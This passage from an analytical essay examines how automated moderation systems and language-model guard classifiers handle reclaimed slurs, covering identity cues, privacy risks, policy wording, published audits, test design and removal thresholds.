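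The 48% also depends heavily on the two rates. With the rates of 32% and 56% from Chance and colleagues, the probability of harm would fall below 50% once p passed 25%.

A cue changes p according to Bayes' rule. Suppose that members of the group write 10% of the posts containing a slur, and that 40% of members show some identity cue, such as a flag in their profile. Suppose also that 2% of other authors show the same cue, perhaps because they are allies. These three numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Then

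chance of membership, given the cue = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.69

Out of 1,000 posts, 100 come from members and 900 from outsiders. The cue appears with 40 of the members' posts and 18 of the outsiders', so 40 of the 58 posts with the cue come from members. A post with the cue has a 36% chance of being harmful, and the classifier lets all 58 through. A post without it has a 6% chance of coming from a member and a 78% chance of being harmful, so the classifier flags the other 942.

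The classifier keeps about 34 harmless posts by members that a word list would have deleted. But it also lets through about 21 harmful posts that the list would have caught, most of them by outsiders with a flag in their profile. It still deletes about 51 harmless posts by members who show no cue.

The proportion of the word's users who are members matters at least as much as the cue. The next table changes only that proportion.

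| Share of posts by members | Chance of harm with the cue | Chance of harm without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 82% |
| 10% | 36% | 78% |
| 50% | 19% | 57% |
| 70% | 17% | 43% |

If members write only 2% of the posts, even a flag in the profile is not enough evidence for the classifier to allow a post, but if they write 70%, it should allow posts without any such cue. A classifier can therefore learn a good deal about an author from where the post appears, even if it has no other information about them.

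In this calculation, members who show a cue are as likely to post something harmful as members who do not, and the same holds for outsiders. The calculation also ignores the rest of the text. A real classifier should let an explicit threat override the result.

### False claims

An outsider who wants to use a slur with contempt can add a flag to his profile in seconds. In the example with a 10% share, once about 4.7% of outsiders show the cue instead of 2%, or only 25 more of the 900, a post with the cue is more likely to be harmful than harmless. The classifier would then have to treat members who show the cue as if they did not. The actual threshold would be lower, since people who fake a cue to get past a filter are presumably more likely than the average outsider to use the slur with contempt.

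Some cues are harder to fake than others. A self-description that has been on a profile for five years is better evidence than one changed yesterday, and a long history of friendly conversation with members of the group is better evidence than any profile. But checking these cues means collecting more information about the author, and a platform has no acceptable way to verify that someone is gay.

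### Privacy and outing

One objection to this approach is that privacy law restricts collecting the information. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats sexual orientation and racial or ethnic origin as special categories of data, which a company may process only under specific exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the information public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule also covers information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, in that case the name of a person's partner. Using a model to guess from someone's writing style that he is gay is therefore hard to justify legally. A platform that uses the word "gay" from a public profile has a stronger legal case, though the fact that the person published it does not make every later use lawful.

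Tedeschini and Fasulo recognise the danger of profiling and stereotyping people. They used the membership labels only to train their model, reported no results about individuals, and describe the labels as signs of affiliation or solidarity that do not establish anyone's identity. But they prompted DeepSeek to decide whether the user belonged to the LGBT community, based on the user's writing and anything else it found relevant. A platform that ran the same prompt on live accounts would be guessing each user's sexuality, whatever it called the result. Visconti and Manzi considered predicting membership but decided against it because, without true labels, the predictions could add bias.

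A platform could also out people while keeping its guesses about them secret, because its filter's decisions are public. If the filter deletes a slur from most accounts but leaves the same words up on one man's account, anyone who knows how the filter works can infer that the platform has classified him as gay. In a country where gay people face prison or violence, that inference could endanger him even if it is wrong.

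For the n-word, a designer would have to guess the speaker's race, and neither QueerReclaimLex nor MultiPRIDE tests this. People are less likely to state their race in a profile than their pronouns, so the guess would probably be based on photographs, names or dialect, which is an unreliable clue.

### Members who show no cue

In the example above, 60% of members show no cue, and the classifier treats them almost exactly like outsiders. They probably include people who have not come out, people who live where coming out is unsafe, and people like the Colombian architect, who may just have put other things in their profile. A filter that excuses slurs only from visibly gay accounts makes them choose between disclosing their sexuality and losing their posts. On Twitch, which bans slurs in profiles, they could not use a reclaimed slur as the cue.

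Cues can also be too broad. A rainbow flag may show that someone is LGBTQ or an ally, but not which slurs they can reclaim. Dorn and colleagues define each slur's in-group as the people its neutral counterpart refers to. All four annotators who answered questions about themselves identified with "queer", two with the f-word, and only one with a slur for trans people. A classifier that treats "LGBTQ" as a single group would accept a slur for trans women from a gay man just because he displays a rainbow flag.

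Guessing group membership from writing style seems the least defensible way to supply this information, because it carries the greatest privacy risk and brought no measurable benefit in MultiPRIDE. Cues in the post or thread are much easier to justify, because the author chose to include them in that conversation. A platform could also let authors mark a post as using a word for their own group, and withdraw the option from people who abuse it. Authors could then choose whether to disclose their membership, though some would have to reveal something they would rather keep private to use the option.

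Telling the classifier where a post appears avoids most of these problems. Moderators of a forum for gay men can tell the classifier that most regular members are gay without recording anything about individual members. The assumption fails when outsiders arrive in large numbers to harass members, so moderators would need a quick way to switch it off. Knowing the setting also doesn't help with posts on an open platform, where friends and strangers write for the same public.

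## Asking a language model to apply a written policy

A classifier that has information about the author still needs a rule for using that information. A platform can give a language model the rule in plain words, but the model may not follow it.

### From a rule to a verdict

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Google's ShieldGemma gets a verdict out of this with a prompt that contains the post, the rule, and the question whether the post violates the rule. The prompt adds that the answer must start with "Yes" or "No". As *ShieldGemma* (2024) explains, the software then compares the probabilities of these two words. With the settings that Google used in its tests,

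score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the post is "The [slur]s are out tonight", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.50, and splits the rest among other words. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or about 0.38. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the post would stay up.

The wording of the rule affects the verdict only by changing the two probabilities. This calculation has no step that checks each exception separately. If a developer adds "reclaimed slurs are not a violation", the new sentence might make "No" more likely only for friendly posts, or for every post that contains a slur.

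### Slurs in the guard models' rules

The four guard models in the table differ in how much their rules reveal and in whether a developer can change them.

| Guard model | Hate rule | Are slurs mentioned? | Can a developer reword the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content that demeans or dehumanises people for a protected trait | No | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | Content that attacks or belittles people for a protected trait; positive references allowed | Yes, racial slurs | Yes |
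| WildGuard | A category for toxic language and hate speech, without a definition | No | No |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on a protected trait | No | No |

ShieldGemma's hate rule lists racial slurs as an example, which covers the n-word, but only the rule's general wording covers the f-word and the b-word. When one friend greets another with the n-word, the example supports flagging the post, but the rule's exception for positive references supports allowing it. Google's sample prompt contains a shorter hate rule with neither the example nor the exception, so two developers who both use "the ShieldGemma policy" may be giving the model different rules.

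Llama Guard's rule also comes in two versions. The wording in the table is from Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, while Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* forbids content that is hateful toward people or perpetuates negative stereotypes. A friendly greeting violates neither version, nor does it violate the definitions in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Developers can choose thresholds for OpenAI's scores, but they cannot add an exception to its definitions.

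WildGuard's rule exists only in its training data, which consists of about 87,000 requests to a chatbot, some paired with replies (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). The model has thirteen categories of risk, but its output does not show which one a text fell under.

### Eight systems and 300 posts

Chance and Chang tested these four guard models on the 300 posts that in-group annotators had labelled for the IYKYK study. They also tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small model they call WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. They used the annotators' majority vote on the type of reclamation as the correct label, counting pride and insular reclamation as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory".

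Chance and Chang gave the general models two prompts. In the short one, they asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, in what context it appeared, and why. In the long one, they added definitions of both uses and of eight contexts, such as quotation and sarcasm, and an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. For ShieldGemma, they instead added to its hate rule a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

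Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only with the long prompt.

These two successes may not be independent. Chance and Chang report labels and written reasons from the moderation service, but according to OpenAI's documentation, it returns only flags and scores. OpenAI also lets developers request moderation scores alongside text that a general model writes. If the labels came from a general model, Chance and Chang may have tested much the same system twice, which would explain why the two sets of results are so similar.

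The service's actual scores for hate and harassment were often too high for reclaimed posts, exceeding the share of annotators who found them derogatory. Many derogatory posts, especially those with the b-word, wrongly scored close to zero for hate.

Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it was developed from, Llama Guard 3 matched Llama 3.1, and WildGuard did far worse than WildChat. The WildGuard comparison is the least informative because *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) lists a Mistral model as WildGuard's base, rather than WildChat. Perspective was among the weakest systems.

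WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its accuracy of 0.37 implies that it flagged about 288 of the 300 posts, and that the other dozen or so were all labelled derogatory. WildGuard is designed to detect harmful user requests to a chatbot, and "The [slur]s are out tonight" isn't a request, so this result doesn't mean that it fails at its intended task. But the result is a good reason not to use it to filter social media.

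Llama Guard 3 is a clearer case of a model that does not follow its own rule. It flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word at high rates, nearly always as hate, although the posts should have passed under a faithful reading of that category. Chance and Chang ran it only once because they treat it as a system that prompts cannot steer. But according to Meta's guide, developers can change the model's behaviour by rewriting the category descriptions. The study did not try adding an exception for reclaimed slurs, so nobody yet knows whether one would have helped.

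Another problem with comparing the guard models is that Chance and Chang counted any flag from Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard as a verdict of "derogatory". A post in which a man tells his "[slur]s" to help him beat someone up could use the word affectionately and still deserve a flag for the threat of violence. The study would count that flag as an error.

### Are the models worst at the n-word?

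All the systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. For the n-word nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. Chance and Chang argue that these systems therefore fail Black users most.

The labels can't support that conclusion. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation, the annotators also agreed with each other most on the b-word, and on the n-word they agreed no more than they would have by labeling at random. Their majority vote on the n-word therefore carries almost no information about the post, and even an ideal classifier would score close to zero against it. With only 100 posts per slur, a kappa can also easily be 0.1 too high or too low by luck.

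Counting "neither" as derogatory adds more noise. An annotator could choose "neither" for a joke about cigarettes or for a quotation, and a model that correctly found no contempt in such a post would be marked wrong. The annotators had also been asked whether each use was derogatory, and their answers would have been better labels for those posts.

The models may well be worse at recognising reclaimed uses of the n-word, as we would expect from the dialect studies. To show this, a study would need posts on which Black annotators mostly agree.

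### Why ShieldGemma's F1 rose

Adding the statement about reclaimed language raised ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, with "reclaimed" as the positive label. A developer who saw only these two scores would probably keep the statement.

But the statement lowered ShieldGemma's scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so almost any change that made it more lenient would have raised F1. The next table illustrates this with invented counts for 59 reclaimed and 41 derogatory posts. I chose the counts in the first two rows to reproduce the two F1 scores.

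| | Reclaimed posts let through | Derogatory posts let through | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 20 of 59 | 10 of 41 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Rule with the statement | 38 of 59 | 22 of 41 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| No filter at all | 59 of 59 | 41 of 41 | 0.74 | 0 |

In this example, adding the statement makes the model allow 18 more reclaimed posts and 12 more derogatory ones. Kappa hardly changes, because the model is barely better at telling the two apart. The last row does not depend on the invented counts. Because 59% of the posts are reclaimed, turning the filter off would give a higher F1 than ShieldGemma got with the statement.

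In the real data, the scores of reclaimed posts fell about twice as far as those of derogatory posts, so the statement may have had some selective effect. Most of that effect must have come from the f-word, unless the mix of slurs differed greatly between the two labels. For the n-word, the two averages fell almost equally (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, derogatory posts fell further (0.05 against 0.02). This is worth testing on a larger sample, because an exception that works for only some slurs is still useful to a platform.

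When the statement only makes the model more lenient, a platform doesn't need it, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would have much the same effect. The higher threshold would also make it more obvious that the platform was accepting more insults in exchange for fewer wrongful deletions.

### Did definitions help the general models?

The long prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Gemma 2 benefited most consistently. For each of the three slurs, more than half of its changed labels became correct. For Llama 3.1 and WildChat, most changes were for the worse.

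It is unclear whether the definitions in the long prompt caused the gains, because the prompt also told the model to assume an in-group author, as the annotators had when they chose the labels. That instruction alone could have moved a model's answers towards theirs, though it might have done little, since telling older models the author's group hardly helped them in the study by Dorn and colleagues. A third prompt with the instruction but no definitions would have separated the two effects.

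The definitions changed the models' stated reasons more clearly than their verdicts. Chance and Chang measured which words were most characteristic of the reasons. With the short prompt, the models described friendly uses of the b-word with words such as "playful" and "affectionately", connected reclaimed uses of the f-word with LGBTQ identity, and sometimes pointed to emojis or hashtags. With the long prompt, their reasons for all three slurs repeated the same few words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride".

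The most telling example is the word "reclamatory", which appears in the long prompt. With that prompt, it became the most characteristic word in the models' reasons for calling a use of the n-word derogatory. It was never characteristic of the reasons they gave with the short prompt. The models apparently learned to write that a use was not reclamatory, which restates the verdict without citing evidence from the post.

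Human moderators also repeat the wording of the rules they apply, so the borrowed vocabulary is not a fault. Word counts also don't measure how carefully a model weighed a post. But they give platforms reason to be cautious about checking a model by reading its explanations, because a model may cite the policy fluently whether its verdict is right or wrong.

With the short prompt, the models' explanations for labeling the n-word as reclaimed mentioned "communities" and "empowerment" but rarely Black people. "Black" became a characteristic word for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 only when the prompt included an instruction to assume an in-group author.

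Definitions were more useful for identifying the context of a slur. GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing among the eight contexts rose from 35% to 40%, and Gemma 2's rose from 25% to 41%. WildChat's fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, because it began to assign nearly everything to the same three contexts. Even 41% is too low for a platform that wants to allow quotations and remove insults, though the contexts overlap and human annotators find them difficult too.

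### Guard models that accept any policy

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Several newer guard models, unlike those in the audit, are trained specifically to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. No published test of these guard models covers reclaimed slurs. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from MultiPRIDE, where the system based on Claude 4.5 Haiku won the English task but missed most of the reclaimed posts.

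The tests do show how well newer models follow other written rules. In May 2026, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* compared models on hate speech policies that Zentropi's own guard model was not trained on. "Violates the policy" is the positive label.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
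| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Zentropi makes CoPE-B-A4B, and a language model helped to produce the correct labels, so small differences in the table mean little. But the large gap between GPT-5.4 and ShieldGemma suggests that the audit understates what a platform could get from a current model. Haiku's low score also suggests that a stronger model might have done better in MultiPRIDE.

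GPT-5.4 did much worse on a different kind of policy, Zentropi's rule on toxic speech. It caught every violation, but only 41% of the posts it flagged were violations. The rule appears to be unusually narrow, since the one for Zentropi's earlier model covered only incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 may have used a broader idea of toxicity than the one in the policy.

*LPG* (2026) reports that guard models that reason freely before answering tend to skim the policy and rely on the idea of safety they learned in training. Such models would be especially likely to miss an exception for reclaimed slurs, because their training has probably taught them to treat those words as hateful. To prevent this, LPG makes the model first state what the user intends, then pick out the relevant rules, and finally name the rule that the text violates. *AdaGuard* (2026) also makes the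 model identify the rules a text breaks. Both designs would make mistakes easier to trace, but they wouldn't help with the post about the bar, because the model would still have to guess the intention from five words.

*Alignment Inertia* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model given a written policy can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. It gives models one policy that allows slurs without dehumanising intent and another that removes all slurs "regardless of intent". This can show whether a model changes its verdict when the policy changes, but a model can apply both policies without recognising reclamation. It could allow both the friend's post and the stranger's under the first policy, since neither calls anyone less than human, and it would remove both under the second.

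OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests using the company's guard model where a domain is highly nuanced or where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. Reclaimed slurs meet both conditions. For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for only 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from.

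That measure is strict, because a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right for only 48% of texts if its errors were independent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Training such a classifier for reclaimed slurs is hardly practical at present, because the existing datasets each contain a few hundred reclaimed uses.

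### Writing an exception that a model can follow

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, the earlier version of Zentropi's model, on the same text paired with contradictory policies. A post might violate a strict policy but not a lenient one, so the model has to use the policy and can't succeed just by learning which posts look hateful.

The method works only with policies that leave little room for judgement. To find ambiguities, the team had a language model rephrase each policy, used an AI tool to label the same texts under both versions, and examined the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 of at least 0.9. They also left out criteria that would require the model to infer an author's intention or use information from outside the text.

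The exception "allow reclaimed slurs" depends on the writer's intention and often on facts outside the text, and the IYKYK annotators could not apply it consistently. CoPE may therefore do well on most hate speech policies but badly on this exception. Its developers have not audited it for fairness between groups.

Short, broad rules cause trouble as well. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg uses CoPE to apply nine platforms' published hate speech rules to test statements. Snapchat's rule forbids content that demeans people for characteristics such as their immigration status, and CoPE also flagged criticism of immigration policy under it. Karg also found that asking the model two questions at once changed its answers, so a platform should probably ask about slurs in a separate prompt.

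Another option could be to replace the exception with one that a model can judge from the text alone, such as "allow a slur if the author applies it to themselves or to a group they call 'us'". A model could apply this much more consistently. But like any rule based on self-reference, it would allow slurs used in self-contempt and would not cover the example of the friend outside the bar.

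## Testing the classifier and handling uncertain posts

A platform that has written an exception for reclaimed slurs, or trained a classifier on them, should test whether it works before deleting posts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because reclaimed uses are usually a small share of posts, so a classifier can get nearly all of them wrong without losing much accuracy. The test also has to include posts that should be removed, because otherwise a classifier that never flags anything would pass.

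### Three sets of posts

The tester first collects reclaimed and derogatory uses of each slur, along with posts that only mention it. Mentions need their own set because a classifier may learn to allow friendly greetings and still delete a post in which a victim describes being called the slur. Annotators from the group the slur targets then label the posts. Where they mostly agree, the classifier is wrong if its label differs from theirs. Where they are divided, the tester can only compare the classifier's score with the share of annotators who would remove the post.

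*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known ready-made test set with reclaimed slurs, though it is several years old. It contains 3,728 short English test cases, grouped into 29 tests that each cover one kind of hateful or harmless text. One test has 81 reclaimed uses, such as "I'm the freshest [slur] in the room", and another has 144 hateful ones, such as "You are just a [slur] to me."

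Five annotators checked each case and agreed almost completely (0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, another score that corrects for chance). The researchers also asked members of the groups concerned whether the reclaimed uses were realistic. Agreement on the IYKYK posts was close to chance, but most of those were real posts. Röttger's team wrote cases with one clear label and dropped any that divided the annotators, so HateCheck covers only the easier cases. Failing it shows a serious weakness, but a classifier that passes may still get posts like "The [slur]s are out tonight" wrong.

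HateCheck also tests posts that quote hate speech to object to it, but the insult quoted in its sample sentence refers to a group by its ordinary name, not a slur, so a tester would have to add sentences that mention slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), its successor for ten other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. A good score on it therefore doesn't show that a classifier can handle reclamation, even in a language like Italian, where MultiPRIDE's organisers found hundreds of reclaimed uses.

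### The same post from two authors

Next, the tester gives the classifier each text twice and changes only the stated author. For an f-word test, the verdicts should look something like this:

| Post | Gay author | Straight author |
|---|---|---|
| "The [slur]s are out tonight" | Keep | Remove |
| "Someone shouted '[slur]' at me on the bus" | Keep | Keep |
| "[slur]s shouldn't be allowed to teach" | Remove | Remove |

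A classifier will get one of the two bar posts wrong if it doesn't use the author's identity, but if it uses nothing else, it will delete the straight man's report of abuse or allow the gay man's attack on gay teachers.

The tester should also run each post twice more, once with no information about the author and once with an irrelevant statement, such as "The author lives in Madrid". If the irrelevant statement changes the score as much as "The author is gay" does, the classifier is reacting to the extra text and not to the author's identity.

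The tester should count how often the classifier changes its verdict on the same posts as the annotators do when the author's group changes. Separate F1 scores for each kind of author, like those in the study by Dorn and colleagues, do not show this. A classifier should not score higher just for changing more verdicts, because the annotators in the IYKYK study would report many posts by in-group authors and leave up many by outsiders.

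*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows that a swap can reveal a gap despite high overall accuracy, although the study swapped the group a sentence was about, not its author. Wang and Song tested four recent Chinese language models on HateCheck in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases a model gets right, was above 0.95 for all four. But one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but treated the version about women as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce the gap. A platform that adds a sentence about reclaimed slurs to its policy should therefore rerun the swap,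 even if the new wording looks clear.

### Error rates for each slur and dialect

An average over several slurs can hide a complete failure on one of them. Perspective got 28% of HateCheck's reclaimed uses right in December 2020. It allowed 12 of the 15 uses of "queer" and 11 of the 15 uses of the b-word, but flagged all 51 uses of the n-word and the f-word. It therefore did no better than a word list on those two slurs, but a platform that looked only at the average might think it was equally unreliable on all four.

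Newer models do better on reclaimed uses of the n-word. Wang and Song report that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless cases about Black people, eight of them reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, so the model allowed 11, while three of the four classifiers that Röttger's team tested allowed none. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since HateCheck has been public for years and its sentences could be in a model's training data. The model still flagged 42% of the reclaimed uses, compared with only about 5% of the other harmless cases about Black people.

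That 42% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 cases, and the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 67%. A tester needs about 400 reclaimed posts for each slur to measure a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, but all the English data in MultiPRIDE contain only 147 reclaimed posts.

To test for dialect bias, the tester needs posts in AAE and standard English, both with and without slurs. Comparing only posts with slurs would miss a classifier that penalises AAE grammar such as "He funny". Ideally, AAE speakers would write the posts, because rewriting rules produce stilted text, which can itself affect scores. The tester should also report errors separately for each group of authors, since a classifier that recognises gay men's reclaimed slurs may still misclassify those of trans people.

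### Better, or just more lenient?

When a new version flags fewer reclaimed posts, the tester has to check whether it also flags fewer derogatory ones. A simple measure is the percentage of derogatory posts flagged minus the percentage of reclaimed posts flagged. This gap is 0 for a word list, which flags every post in both groups, and also when there is no filter. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

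The next table shows the gap between classifiers' results on HateCheck's hateful slurs and on its reclaimed ones. The first two classifiers are versions of BERT, an early language model. Röttger's team trained them on the 2017 and 2018 tweet sets from the dialect bias studies. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation product. The last row comes from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025).

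| Classifier | Hateful slurs flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2017 tweets | 60.4% | 60.5% | −0.1 |
| BERT, 2018 tweets | 41.0% | 66.7% | −25.7 |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% | −5.6 |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% | −31.5 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8% | 70.7% | 24.1 |

None of the four older classifiers flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones. The comparison is slightly unfair because the hateful cases include slurs for Muslims, immigrants and disabled people that the reclaimed cases do not, and a classifier might not detect some of those words. Even so, SiftNinja seems to have reacted to little besides a few particular words, since it caught only 9% of all the hateful cases in HateCheck but flagged four out of five reclaimed slurs.

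Llama 3 was much better than Perspective at telling reclaimed slurs from hateful ones. It flagged about as many reclaimed slurs as Perspective did, but it caught nearly all the hateful ones. A test that measured only false positives would have shown no improvement in five years.

The gap also reveals false improvements. If an update lowers the flagged shares of derogatory and reclaimed posts by the same amount, the gap does not change and the classifier has only become more lenient. This is mostly what happened to ShieldGemma when a sentence about reclaimed language was added to its policy. A stricter check is to adjust the old version's threshold until it misses as many derogatory posts as the new one. If the new version still flags fewer reclaimed posts, it is better at distinguishing them from derogatory ones.

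### What happens to 10,000 posts

Test sets usually contain far more reclaimed uses than a platform would see, so the tester still has to work out what the error rates mean for ordinary posts. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts containing slurs, of which 860 are reclaimed, close to the share in MultiPRIDE's English data, and the rest, for simplicity, are all derogatory. A classifier recognises 60% of the reclaimed posts, and half of the posts it labels "reclaimed" are correctly labelled. The platform keeps every post labelled "reclaimed" and removes the rest.

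| | Kept | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed | 516 | 344 | 860 |
| Derogatory | 516 | 8,624 | 9,140 |
| Total | 1,032 | 8,968 | 10,000 |

The classifier keeps 516 reclaimed posts that a word list would have deleted, but it still removes 344 others and lets through 516 insults. It labels 9,140 posts correctly. A word list that deleted all 10,000 posts would also be correct on 9,140, so both have an accuracy of 91.4%.

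This classifier is also much better than any English system in MultiPRIDE. With the best English system's error rates, the platform would spare about 320 reclaimed posts and let through about 660 others.

In reality, many of the non-reclaimed posts are harmless mentions. Some of the 516 non-reclaimed posts that the classifier lets through would therefore be harmless, and some of the 8,624 it removes would be further mistakes. Counting these mentions as harmless makes the classifier look better compared with the word list, which deletes every mention.

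### When should a post come down?

Whether the classifier in the example is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, R the cost of wrongly removing a harmless post, and K the cost of wrongly keeping a harmful one. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and keeping it is a mistake with probability p, so

expected cost of removing = (1 − p) × R

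expected cost of keeping = p × K

Removing the post is better when p × K is greater than (1 − p) × R. Solving for p gives the rule:

remove if p > R / (R + K)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. The next table shows what happens when one is twice as bad as the other, including the total number of mistakes in the 10,000-post example, weighted by how bad they are.

| Costs | Remove if the probability of harm is above | Total cost, word list | Total cost, classifier |
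|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (R = 1, K = 1) | 50% | 860 | 860 |
| Wrongful removal twice as bad (R = 2, K = 1) | 67% | 1,720 | 1,204 |
| Wrongful retention twice as bad (R = 1, K = 2) | 33% | 860 | 1,376 |

The posts that the classifier labels "reclaimed" have a 50% chance of being harmful. A platform that thinks wrongly removing a post is worse than wrongly keeping one should keep them. A platform that thinks the opposite should delete them, and might as well use the word list instead of the classifier. Which mistake the platform thinks is worse matters less for clearer posts. In the earlier example of profile flags, posts by authors without a flag (78% likely to be harmful) would be removed at all three thresholds, while posts by authors with a flag (36% likely) would be removed only at the lowest.

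Wrongly deleting a greeting harms the person who posted it. The harm may be small for one post among friends, but a drag performer who gets bookings through Instagram can lose income. Leaving an insult up harms the person it targets and other members of the group who read it. Both errors therefore largely harm the same group and mostly don't affect the platform's staff, which is a good reason for the group to have a say in the threshold. The harm also varies between posts, so a platform could reasonably use a lower threshold for a reply to a stranger than for a post in a private group.

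The rule works only if p is a real probability, meaning that about 60% of posts scored 0.6 are harmful. A platform therefore has to check a classifier's scores against labelled posts before applying the rule.

### Reviewers, appeals and warning labels

A platform can ask a person to review a doubtful post instead of keeping or removing it automatically. Suppose that either kind of mistake has a loss of 1, that a review has a loss of 0.2, and that reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. A review then has an expected loss of 0.3, which is less than that of an automatic decision if p is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the 10,000-post example, reviewers would make about 103 mistakes on the 1,032 doubtful posts, compared with the classifier's 516.

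Sending uncertain posts to reviewers only works if the classifier reports lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Wang and Song had four models rate their confidence in each answer. For GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash, confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes, so a platform that sent reviewers only the verdicts below 0.9 would miss most of them.

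An error rate of 10% may also be too optimistic for reviewers who see only the post. Three of the five moderators who judged the Arabic Instagram post got it wrong, even though its caption explained that the author was reclaiming the words. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues which found that human users also disproportionately flag posts in which people describe racial discrimination. Reviewers need to see the thread and, ideally, have some familiarity with the community.

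**Appeals** can reach the 344 reclaimed posts that the classifier confidently removed and no reviewer saw. They also let users explain how they and their friends use the word, so the platform doesn't have to guess at anyone's identity. If half of these users appealed and reviewers were right 90% of the time, about 155 posts would return. If a tenth of the people who posted insults also appealed, reviewers would wrongly restore about 86 insults. But restoring a greeting three days later does little good, and some users will not want to explain their sexuality to a company. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was already asking in 2020 for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal.

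A **warning label** hides a post until the reader chooses to open it. This makes both mistakes less harmful, since friends can still read a greeting and a passer-by is less likely to see an insult. It does little for someone who receives the insult as a direct reply, since they will probably open it. A label on a harmless post also implies that something is wrong with how its author talks. Labels therefore seem most useful for public posts that address nobody in particular, such as the one about the bar.

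### Moderation by the community

Lauwerends describes how members of Blacksky, a social media community built by and for Black users, help decide what moderators should look for by voting on new moderation labels through a tool called the People's Assembly. Existing labels cover anti-Black harassment, abuse of Black women, and "digital blackface", in which non-Black people use Black identities or images of Black people to express themselves. Members can report posts under these labels, and a trust and safety team works with them.

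Lauwerends does not mention a rule for reclaimed slurs, but the arrangement would work well for one. The people who vote would be affected by both kinds of mistake, so they are well placed to choose the threshold. Moderators who belong to the community are also more likely to recognise a friendly use, and they can assume that most authors are members of the group.

A vote would settle the rule, but a large minority might still dislike it. The Black annotators in the IYKYK study could not agree on which n-word posts by outsiders to report. A majority could also outvote smaller groups, such as Black trans members, on words that target them. The rule would protect people only within that community, so a Black user who posts the same greeting on Instagram would still be subject to Meta's decision.

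### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

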